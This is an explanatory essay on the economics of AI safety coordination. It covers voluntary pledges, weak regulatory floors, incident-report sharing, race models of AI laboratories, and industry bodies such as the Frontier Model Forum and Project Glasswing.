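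A voluntary promise can help bring about such a rule. By the 1970s, DuPont's patents on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals it sold as Freon, had expired and profit margins were low. In 1988, after new evidence that CFCs damage the ozone layer, the company promised to stop making them by 1999. It was well ahead of its competitors in developing substitutes. In 1990, governments tightened the Montreal Protocol to phase out CFCs. Lyon argues that DuPont's promise showed regulators that a ban was affordable, a claim they might not have believed from a lobbyist.

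The ban probably helped the public, because the benefit of protecting the ozone layer was large compared with any loss of competition. But Lyon warns that a regulator that mainly wants to help a domestic company could respond to the same kind of signal with a rule that raises prices and does little for the environment.

Some coordination among competitors is useful, however. Maxwell and colleagues find cases in which firms would cut pollution to forestall a law if they could decide together, but would do nothing if they acted separately. Because forestalling the law benefits consumers in their model, they conclude that antitrust law should allow firms to coordinate on pollution. The firms in the model agree only on how much to clean up and then compete for sales, so the argument does not justify an agreement that also limits output or fixes prices.

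### When a low standard makes a product less safe

A low standard can lead firms to do less safety work than they would have done without it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a product that two firms build in turn. An upstream developer makes a general-purpose AI model, and a downstream firm adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Either firm can make the product safer, at a cost that rises with the square of the safety it adds. A safer product brings in more revenue, which the firms share in a proportion they agree on beforehand.

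The model concerns regulation rather than pledges. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety, or floor, that the downstream firm must meet to sell the product. The table shows the results when revenue equals the final level of safety, each firm's cost equals the square of the safety it adds, and the firms split the revenue equally.

| Floor on the downstream firm | Developer adds | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
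|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.023 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |

Without a floor, the developer adds 0.25 because a safer product earns it more. With a floor of 0.45, it can add nothing and rely on the downstream firm to meet the floor. Its revenue falls slightly, from 0.25 to 0.225, but it saves its entire safety cost of 0.0625. The downstream firm stops at 0.45 because extra safety would cost it more than it would earn, so the product ends up less safe than it would be without the floor.

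In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. With a lower floor, the developer still adds safety, because it would lose too much revenue by adding nothing. A floor of 0.5 or more cannot reduce safety, because the product would reach only 0.5 without a rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, for every split of the revenue that gives both firms a share, some weak floor reduces safety. The range of floors that do so is wider when the developer's share is larger.

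They also show that regulating both firms can solve the problem. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. The firms cannot achieve this with a verbal agreement, because once the developer has reached 0.5, the downstream firm would earn 0.31 by stopping at 0.75 and so would break the agreement.

The same weakness makes it harder for a low pledge to backfire. Suppose the downstream firm promises a safety level of 0.45 and the developer responds by adding nothing. The downstream firm would earn 0.023 by keeping its promise and 0.063 by breaking it and adding only 0.25. The developer would then earn 0.125, less than the 0.188 it gets by doing its usual share, so it will not cut back if it foresees the broken promise.

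So the result applies to pledges only if the downstream firm would lose more than it gained by breaking them, perhaps because a contract or an important customer holds it to the pledge. The developer must also know about the pledge before it decides how much to invest, and must not have made a similar pledge itself. The promised level must be below what the two firms would have reached anyway, but not so far below that the developer would lose by investing less.

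Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no backfiring in a different model of the same supply chain. In that model, a floor below the level firms would choose anyway changes nothing, and a higher floor never reduces investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and to their treatment of competition and bargaining. Timing is one important difference. Tsoy's developer invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards, so it can charge customers for part of what its safety work saves them. In the example above, the firms have already fixed their shares, so the developer gains nothing by reducing its partner's costs. Which model is closer to reality may depend on how AI companies write their contracts, and neither paper tests its model on data from actual firms.

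### When more safety spending lowers market welfare

Tsoy's model also shows that competing firms can spend too much on some kinds of safety. One developer sells access to an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Extra training on safety data reduces mistakes, which cost these businesses money through fines or lost reputation. A business that makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take customers from its competitors. This benefits the business but not the industry as a whole, so each business has a reason to spend more than the group would want.

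Tsoy compares this spending with the level that maximizes market welfare, defined as the firms' profits plus the benefit that consumers get from what they buy. Let m be the number of competing businesses and γ a measure, between 0 and 1, of how similar their products are. Downstream businesses do more safety training than would maximize market welfare when γ²(m − 1) + γ is greater than 2. This cannot happen with two businesses. It happens with four if γ is above about 0.67, and with ten if γ is above about 0.42.

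If there are ten businesses, γ is 0.8 and the cost of mistakes is inversely proportional to the amount of safety training, the businesses do about 17 per cent too much training. A pledge to do more would lower market welfare further. But the developer may do too little safety work, because it receives only part of the benefit that this work brings to customers. A pledge from the developer could therefore raise market welfare.

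Market welfare leaves out the harm that mistakes do directly to consumers. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix, and it can reverse the result. In the example with ten businesses, if training can reduce harm to consumers as effectively as it reduces the businesses' own losses, spending is too low once avoidable mistakes cause consumers more than about 41 cents of uncompensated harm for every dollar they cost the businesses. Harm that training cannot prevent has the opposite effect, because safer models are cheaper to use and businesses then sell more, which increases that harm. Tsoy's model also excludes catastrophic risks, so it cannot show that AI companies spend too much on preventing disasters.

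The model gives a reason to be suspicious when competitors set a safety standard together. If the ten businesses chose the amount of training that maximized their combined profit, they would do only about 38 per cent as much as when they compete. An agreement to limit "excessive" safety work would raise their profits but cut training far below the level that is best for market welfare.

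## What do firms outside an agreement gain from it?

In the six-firm example, an outsider received the same benefit from each careful member as the members did. Real firms can sometimes withhold part of the benefit from outsiders. A firm that works out why an accident happened can tell everyone, only its partners, or nobody. It has less control over the industry's reputation, which outsiders share even if members object. A firm's safety reports may also contain commercially useful information.

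### Six firms and their incident reports

Suppose four of an industry's six firms each agree to write a report on one safety incident. Writing a report leaves a firm worse off by 8, because of the staff time and embarrassment, and every other firm that reads it gains 5. Each member writes one report and reads three, for a net gain of 7. A member that doesn't write its report still reads the other three and gains 15. An outsider that can read all four gains 20.

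If anyone can read the reports, the agreement shrinks from four members to three. A member that leaves earns 15 instead of 7, because the other three still gain by sharing and continue to do so. Those three earn 2 each, and none of them leaves, because the remaining two would lose 3 each by sharing and would stop.

If only members can read the reports, outsiders earn 0. The fifth firm then earns 12 by joining and the sixth earns 17, so all six firms join.

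| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns if reports are open | All six firms, open | All six firms, members only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 15 | 51 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 20 | 68 | 28 |
| 5 | 12 | 25 | 85 | 60 |
| 6 | 17 | – | 102 | 102 |

Restricting access to reports benefits the industry only if it leads enough outsiders to join. Open reports with three members are worth 51 in total, while a closed group is worth 28 with four members and 60 with five. The restriction therefore has to raise membership to at least five of the six firms. These totals exclude the harm to the public if an outsider repeats an accident that a report would have prevented.

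The restriction also does nothing to stop members from withholding reports. In a closed group of six, a firm that withholds its report earns 25 instead of 17. Members could refuse access to any firm that contributes nothing, but they would first have to find out that it had an incident to report.

### Does sharing lead to more safety research?

Sharing also affects how much firms spend on research. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two firms that choose how much research to do and then compete for customers. Research that lowers a firm's unit cost by 1 also lowers its rival's by β, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the spillover.

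A firm's research cuts its rival's costs but also makes the firm a stronger competitor. With the linear demand the model assumes, the rival gains overall if β is above one half and loses if it is below. Firms ignore this effect when they choose their research separately, but take it into account when they choose it together while still competing for sales. Cooperation therefore increases research when β is above one half and reduces it when β is below.

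For example, suppose the price falls by 1 for each extra unit sold, the highest price any customer would pay is 10 above the initial unit cost, and lowering that cost by x costs a firm x². If β is 0.8, each firm lowers its cost by 1.75 when the firms choose separately and by 3.13 when they choose together. If β is 0.2, each lowers its cost by 2.63 when they choose separately and by 1.59 when they choose together. Firms in this model always do less research than would be best for society, so cooperation on research raises welfare when β is 0.8 and lowers it when β is 0.2.

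This makes the case for cooperation stronger for safety methods that competitors can easily copy than for methods that a firm could keep secret and use to win customers. But the model has only two firms, so it does not cover knowledge that also reaches outsiders, and the research in it lowers costs rather than protecting the public.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) found in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* that firms that share information spend less on security, because each can rely partly on what the other has learned. Security may rise or fall as a result. Suppose two firms each spend 10, and sharing makes half of each firm's spending useful to the other. Each then has protection worth 15. If both cut their spending to 8, each has 12, which is still more than the 10 it had without sharing, but if both cut it to 6, each has only 9. The firms gain because a given level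 of protection costs less, but without some further incentive each would rather read the other's information and withhold its own.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, modelled competing firms and found that sharing security information and spending on security reinforce each other. Sharing was worth more to larger firms and in industries with similar products. Large AI developers selling similar models seem to fit that description. Whether sharing leads them to spend more on safety probably depends on how much their customers care about safety.

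### A reputation that members cannot keep to themselves

The chemical industry provides evidence on reputation. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured how accidents at American chemical plants and refineries affected the share prices of other companies with chemical operations. They studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal, and tracked how far share prices departed from expected levels over the five days after each one.

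Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 per cent. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1 per cent. After the programme began, it was negligible.

The improvement was in how accidents at member firms affected other firms. Before the programme, an accident at a firm in the trade association hurt other firms' shares by about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident elsewhere. Afterwards, it hurt them by about 0.3 points less. But when an accident happened, members' shares fared no better than those of non-members. Non-members got the same protection, so this benefit gave them no reason to join.

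*The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* considers two reasons a firm might stay in such a programme. Members may receive something outsiders do not, or they may want to preserve a programme that helps the whole industry. Barnett and King's result suggests that protection from other firms' accidents is not limited to members, though other benefits may be. The wish to preserve the programme is strongest in a firm that thinks the programme would collapse if it left, like each member of the three-firm coalition above.

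It is harder to say whether society gained. Share prices fall partly because investors expect new rules or lost customers, and fear of such a fall gives firms a reason to put pressure on careless competitors. The public probably benefited if investors stayed calm because plants were safer or because people nearby understood the risks better, but it lost some of its protection if they stayed calm because the industry had become better at public relations and lobbying.

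Barnett and King favour openness as the explanation for the decline. Members gave thousands of plant tours and helped one another respond to emergencies. But share prices cannot show whether plants became safer, and earlier studies had found that members did not cut their pollution faster than other firms. Fading memories of Bhopal could also have caused the decline, but when Barnett and King added the time since the disaster to their model, it had no significant effect.

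### Information that helps competitors

Information about how to build a product can harm society if it helps a less careful firm catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that compete to deploy risky technologies. When the states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state uses the technology only if it catches up with the leader. If companies behave the same way, a report that helps a firm outside the agreement catch up could create a new danger.

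Fear of helping competitors can keep a firm out of an agreement, but a leader can also attract members by sharing its knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the leader shares technical discoveries with a competitor that agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The competitor loses access if it breaks the pact, so in this model sharing knowledge gives the competitor more reason to join.

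### Why knowing a rival's progress can raise the risk

Companies may take more risks after learning how advanced their competitors are, even if they learn nothing about how to catch up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

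If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses s = μ/(en). If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. If all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. In each case s cannot exceed 1. When e is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster, while one that is 1 ahead takes no risk.

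Their formulas give these chances of disaster with two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest because no team knows that it is behind or that a rival is close. Which of the last two columns is more dangerous depends on μ. When teams know only their own capabilities, a disaster requires the winner, and therefore every team, to be weak. When capabilities are public, a disaster requires only that the two best teams be close. As μ rises, it becomes unlikely that every team is weak before it becomes unlikely that the best two are close, so public information becomes more dangerous.

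The model concerns knowledge of capabilities rather than safety methods, so it gives no reason to avoid sharing a better way to test an AI model. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which matters because lower enmity reduces the risk in all three cases.

They assume that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models a race between two states that allows for luck. A parameter m, called decisiveness, determines how much a lead raises the chance of winning. If one state's capability minus safety is 0.2 higher than its rival's, that state wins 55 per cent of the time when m is 1, 77 per cent when m is 6 and 98 per cent when m is 20.

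Public information leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut back on safety if they learn they are close. The second effect is larger only if small leads usually decide the race. In one simulation, public information was more dangerous than private information only when m, which measures how decisive small leads are, was above about 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to be less decisive early in research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more decisive near the end.

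The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the argument. The United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and began a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Credible information might have prevented some of that race. Information had the opposite effect in the satellite race, where the public launch of Sputnik led the United States to speed up a programme that was only four months behind. Two examples cannot test the model, and companies may not behave like states. But they suggest that the effect of publishing what a laboratory's models can do depends on how close its competitors are.

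In another version of the model, the loser's technology can cause a disaster too. Each state then invests less in safety, because it receives only part of the benefit. This version may describe AI better than a race with a single winner, since many companies release models and any of them could cause an accident.

### What AI companies share, and with whom

AI developers share safety information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta had also joined by June 2026, when the Forum's director listed its six members to a US House committee (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). xAI was not on the list, though it later signed the White House accord.

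All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. These are weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards); threats, such as groups trying to steal or manipulate a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone to develop a biological weapon. Only members take part, and because the agreement covers capabilities, they may have a better idea of one another's progress than outsiders have. Neither race model examines this mixed case.

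The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It gave no figures for each company's contribution, and the Forum has an interest in presenting its work as successful. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, noted that very few details of how the sharing works were public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether every member contributes or some only read what the others send.

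Firms outside the Frontier Model Forum receive some of its knowledge through its published reports on safety practices. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a three-tier scheme for deciding how widely to share the results of biological safety tests, since publishing them could create risks. Governments may learn more than the public. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) suggests developers could voluntarily brief officials on new capabilities or early findings from their own tests.

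In April 2026, companies also turned to the Forum to deal with distillation, training a model on the outputs of a more powerful one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced plans on 6 April to share information about Chinese-linked attempts to copy their models, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from FDD, a national-security research institute in Washington. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the sharing had already begun.

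Distillation is a harmful spillover if Meserole is right that it transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards. But outsiders get the information from the product rather than from something like an incident report, so a developer can be copied whether or not it joins the agreement. Help in detecting distillation could be a reason to join.

The benefit to the public is less clear, because the developers also want to protect their revenue. Stopping distillation could make dangerous capabilities harder to obtain, but it could also leave customers paying more. According to City AM, Pinterest and Airbnb have experimented with cheaper Chinese models. The risk of higher prices for businesses like these is one reason antitrust law limits what the developers can tell one another.

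Project Glasswing restricts access to a model rather than to reports about one. In spring 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its Claude Mythos Preview model to the public, because attackers could use it to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Instead, it gave more than 40 companies access so they could find and fix weaknesses in important systems, as Madhavi Singh describes in ProMarket. The group included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike. OpenAI, Meta and many smaller security companies were not part of it.

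### Does closing the circle leave outsiders less safe?

Restricting access may stop free-riding, but it can leave outsiders exposed to dangers that members know how to avoid. Singh objects that under Glasswing, Google could use Mythos to secure its browser while the makers of competing products could not, so their products might be more vulnerable once the model became widely available.

How serious this is depends on the alternative. If Anthropic had kept the model to itself, outsiders would have been no better protected and would have missed out on repairs to software they use but do not make. If it had released the model to everyone, outsiders could have searched their own systems for weaknesses, but attackers could have searched those systems too. Meserole defends such programmes on the grounds that they let defenders use the new capabilities first. That helps outsiders most if they have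 time to make repairs before attackers obtain similar tools, and the companies in Singh's example may not have that time.

Free-riding is a poor reason to exclude small security companies from Glasswing. In the example with six firms, closing the reports to outsiders worked because they could respond by joining. A small security company cannot join Glasswing unless Anthropic invites it, and Singh notes that the selection criteria were unclear. Excluding such a company makes sense only if giving it access would increase the risk of misuse, or if Anthropic could not supervise more users. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for trusted security specialists, may help some of those Glasswing leaves out.

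The risk of misuse can also justify keeping a report private. With four members and two outsiders, publishing a report is worth 10 to the outsiders. Publication may help attackers do much more harm than that if the report describes a jailbreak that still works, but the harm may be close to zero if developers have already fixed the fault it describes. Members could also send the report privately to the two outsiders, who would gain the same 10 as long as they kept it secret.

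The Frontier Model Forum has said it plans to try something similar, with a pilot that would share information with non-member companies, starting with other frontier AI developers. Requiring these companies to contribute their own reports would reduce free-riding, though some might then prefer to go without the information.

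## If some AI laboratories slow down, do the others?

A laboratory that slows its research makes a shared disaster less likely, and its competitors can free-ride on that. The slowdown also gives them a better chance of reaching the market first, which may tempt them to hurry.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this problem with three competing laboratories. The numbers are part of a scenario and are not estimates of the actual risk from AI. The model covers what the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls the takeoff period, which begins when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when an AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the group estimates that this period would last 18 months at full speed.

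### What a month of delay is worth

Each laboratory divides its compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) between serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. At full speed, 45 per cent goes to customers, 50 per cent to capability research and 5 per cent to safety. Total compute doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do. Capability research goes twice as fast with four times the compute. More capable models also speed up the research, so the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3.

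Cutting a laboratory's research share from 50 to 25 per cent delays the end of the takeoff period only from 18 months to 22.1 months, because compute keeps growing.

In the model, hazard comes from having a powerful AI system in use, which adds risk every month, and from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, which adds risk with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both, and it builds up at a steady monthly rate even while capability research pauses. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. So a slower laboratory knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous level, but it also spends longer at that level.

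Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 1 per cent a month gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 after a year. A cumulative hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), which is about 11 per cent in this case.

Gan defines the value of a month as the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. If all three laboratories cut their research share from 50 to 25 per cent, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 66 per cent and cumulative hazard falls from 1.39 to 1.08. This reduction of 0.31 comes from 4.1 months of delay, so a month is worth about 7.5 per cent on average. The first month is worth slightly more, 8.3 per cent, and later months are worth less.

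### Why each laboratory hurries

A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories leaves all of them with nothing. Otherwise, each ends the period with a valuable business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership, worth three times as much as one laboratory's business. A laboratory's chance of winning the prize is proportional to e^(−0.075T), where T is the month in which it finishes. A laboratory that finishes a year before two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. Money that comes a month later is worth 0.25 per cent less.

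Suppose one of three laboratories racing at full speed finishes a month earlier. This adds about 0.0275 to cumulative hazard, so each laboratory loses 2.75 per cent of its expected profits. The laboratory that hurries counts its own loss but not the equal losses of the other two. It gains 0.25 per cent by getting its money sooner and 2.5 per cent by improving its odds of winning the prize. These gains equal its own loss, so it has no reason to go faster or slower.

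Under a common rule, if all three finished a month earlier, each would lose 8.25 per cent through the extra hazard and gain only 0.25 per cent. None would improve its odds, because none would get ahead of the others. The three would therefore do better to keep slowing down until the benefit of another month's delay fell to 0.25 per cent.

Let N be the number of laboratories, r the monthly discount rate, κ the sensitivity of the prize to a head start (0.075 here) and π the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain (0.5). Under a common rule, the laboratories accept another month of delay if its value is at least r. A racing laboratory accepts it only if its value is at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where the first term is 0.75 per cent and the second, which comes from the prize, is 7.5 per cent.

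### Racing against a common rule

| | Research share of compute | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three laboratories, prize drawn by lot | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The first row consists of assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, assumed the 50 per cent, and then chose the value of κ that would make racing laboratories behave this way. The other rows are results, which depend on another judgement from that example, that strict safety rules would cut the probability to about 40 per cent. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause would achieve the same cut, and used this to set how quickly safety research reduces the hazard.

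Drawing the prize by lot removes the reward for speed and lowers the risk by 63 of the 69 percentage points that separate racing from the common rule. The prize matters less if each laboratory already takes into account the losses that its added hazard causes its rivals. Making laboratories count those losses while keeping the reward for speed lowers the risk to 33 per cent, and drawing the prize by lot as well then accounts for only 39 per cent of the total reduction. Averaged over the two orders in which these changes can be made, the reward for speed accounts for about 65 per cent of the gap.

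By the end of the 69 months, even a research share of 0.06 per cent is about three times as much compute as a racing laboratory devotes to research at the start, because total compute grows almost 3,000-fold. The result therefore depends on almost six years of exponential growth in compute, even though capabilities improve much more slowly. It also depends on the assumption that the danger ends with the takeoff period.

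The common rule is best for the laboratories but may not be best for society. Gan's model leaves out the public's losses in a catastrophe, which would favour an even slower pace, and customers' losses from waiting over four years longer for the most capable AI models, which would favour a faster one.

### When only one laboratory holds back

Gan also calculates what happens when one laboratory cuts its research share and the other two respond as suits them best.

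| Restrained laboratory's share | Rivals' share | Risk if one is restrained | Risk if all are restrained | Part of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals slow down only a little. If they had stayed at 50 per cent in the first case, the risk would have been about 61 per cent, so most of the reduction in risk comes from the restrained laboratory's own caution.

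When one of three laboratories slows down, each rival's chance of winning rises from a third towards a half. The rivals then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down too. But they also have a reason to speed up, because a month's lead changes the odds more in a close contest between two laboratories than in one between three. If one of N laboratories slows down slightly, the others do too only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times one laboratory's business. With three laboratories, the threshold is three times, which is the value Gan assumes, so a slight slowdown by one has no effect on the others. If the prize were smaller, they would speed up, offsetting part of the benefit.

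Gan's formulas can also show whether a pledge to keep to 0.06 per cent would be stable. The table gives each laboratory's expected profit as a multiple of the value of its business without the prize.

| Laboratories that keep to 0.06% | Each of these earns | Each of the others earns | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.5 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 57% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.7 | about 17% |
| 3 | 1.6 | – | 6% |

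Each of the three laboratories earns about three times as much when all keep the pledge as in the race. But a laboratory that breaks the pledge while the other two keep it earns 2.7 instead of 1.6. If only two have pledged, either would earn 1.0 instead of 0.8 by leaving, and a laboratory that pledges alone earns less than it did in the race. A pledge with one, two or three members is therefore unstable, and Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold.

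The third row is more encouraging about outsiders. If two laboratories actually held back, the third would do best with a research share of about 4 per cent, far below the 50 per cent it would choose in a race. Its chance of winning would already be above 85 per cent, so hurrying would barely improve its odds and would risk a large expected profit. The other laboratories' choices therefore depend heavily on how many have already slowed down.

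### Auditing safety without limiting speed

The White House accord calls for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each laboratory would still gain as much by finishing earlier as it would without the accord.

Such an agreement could still lower the risk by leading laboratories to do more safety work. If each devoted 25 per cent of its compute to safety instead of 5, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. That is a larger improvement than one laboratory achieves by almost stopping its capability research. The improvement would be larger still if the laboratories did not respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, the maximum possible with a quarter of their compute going to safety. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would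 be 4.1 per cent.

Audits might instead make each hour of safety research more productive. If safety knowledge built up 25 per cent faster and the laboratories kept to the same pace, the risk would fall to 63 per cent. But the laboratories would speed up, so the risk would fall only to 66 per cent. When Gan tries larger improvements, this speed-up again cancels about a quarter to a third of the benefit.

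These calculations cannot show whether the accord's audits will work, because the model does not include auditing. They also assume that auditors cannot delay a release, a power that would let them affect speed as well as safety.

### Publishing every discovery

In the model, if all three laboratories published their capability findings immediately, the race would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. They would work from the same knowledge and finish together, so none could win the prize by hurrying.

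Publication also changes how a laboratory weighs the danger. Suppose its published findings bring the finish forward by a month for all three laboratories. It gains 0.25 per cent from earlier profits but bears the full 8.25 per cent loss from the extra hazard, because every laboratory has sped up. The industry would make the same comparison under a common rule.

Real releases differ from those in Gan's model in at least three ways. A laboratory that delays publication keeps its head start until it publishes. It may also keep some research private, which gives it another reason to work faster. Published findings also reach foreign competitors, whom the model leaves out. *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that shared knowledge can create a new danger by letting a less careful competitor catch up. Gan's result also does not apply to publishing safety findings or disclosing how much compute a laboratory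 spends on safety, since neither stops a laboratory from getting ahead.

### Where Gan's conclusions change

The case for slowing down depends on safety research continuing to reduce the hazard. If the research achieved nothing, a month of delay would only expose the world to dangerous models for longer. Racing laboratories would then not slow down, and a common rule would not require them to.

The size of the prize and the reward for a head start determine how hard laboratories race. If a head start mattered half as much as in Gan's main scenario, they would devote 8 per cent of their compute to research and the risk would be 49 per cent. If it mattered twice as much, they would devote 95 per cent, the maximum, and the risk would be 81 per cent. Gan has no data on how much a head start is worth, so the race could be much milder or fiercer than in the main scenario.

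Coordination helps less when the initial risk is lower. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. In that case, the prize accounts for only 44 per cent of the gap on average, so the losses that laboratories ignore matter more. If the probability at full speed is below about 12 per cent, laboratories would put more than half of their compute into research even without a prize. Gan mentions surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were between 5 and 10 per cent, but argues that the probability should be higher for a takeoff at full speed.

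If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes laboratories settle on a 50 per cent research share, because the same danger is concentrated in fewer months and hurrying avoids more of it. If κ stays at 0.075, laboratories race at the 95 per cent limit. A common rule still lowers the risk, from 77 per cent with racing to 9.8 per cent for a nine-month takeoff.

### Does the number of laboratories matter?

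In Gan's main scenario, two racing laboratories put 11 per cent of their compute into research and face a 53 per cent risk, while four put in 95 per cent and face an 81 per cent risk. With an extra laboratory in the race, each of the others has another rival to take the prize from and ignores that rival's losses too.

These figures are for the case where adding a laboratory adds no danger if all of them keep the same pace. If each new laboratory brings its own hazard instead, the value at which a racing laboratory accepts another month of delay peaks at three laboratories and then falls slightly. Each may then race less hard as more join, but in Gan's calculations, which cover one to five laboratories, total risk still rises because there are more laboratories.

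*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In it, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely if AGI arrives. Splitting a fixed amount of resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. In Gan's model, each laboratory brings its own compute, so an extra laboratory increases the industry's total resources as well as its rivalry.

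Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which a firm no longer expects to gain from achieving AGI. The danger is so great that the firm expects to lose, but it races anyway. For example, suppose AGI carries a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm 150, and otherwise brings the winner 100. The winner loses 25 on average, but a firm that leaves the race to an equally dangerous rival loses 75, so it would rather win than withdraw. According to a UChicago Harris (2026) article about the research, this could be why some AI executives warn of disaster while investing billions in the technology. They may also support regulation because it would free their own companies from pressure to keep up.

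The critical size also determines whether limits on computing power help. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In an industry below the critical size, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but in an industry above it, more resources make AGI more dangerous. A government that limits computing power in a concentrated industry could therefore delay AGI but make it less safe.

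*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, finds the opposite result, that a race becomes less reckless as more firms join. Its model assumes that the probability of catastrophe depends only on the firm with the loosest safety restrictions, and that looser restrictions give a firm a stronger product. With more competitors, a slight loosening is less likely to decide who wins, so each firm has less reason to take the risk.

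The stronger that temptation is, the harder it is to sustain strict safety limits. Its strength is α(N − 1)v/(N(N + v)), where N is the number of firms, α measures how decisive a stronger product is, and v is the value of winning to the most reckless firm divided by its loss in a catastrophe. If v is 0.5, this comes to 0.100α with two firms, 0.095α with three and 0.043α with ten. If v is above 1, meaning that the firm would gain more from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe, the temptation is stronger with three firms than with two.

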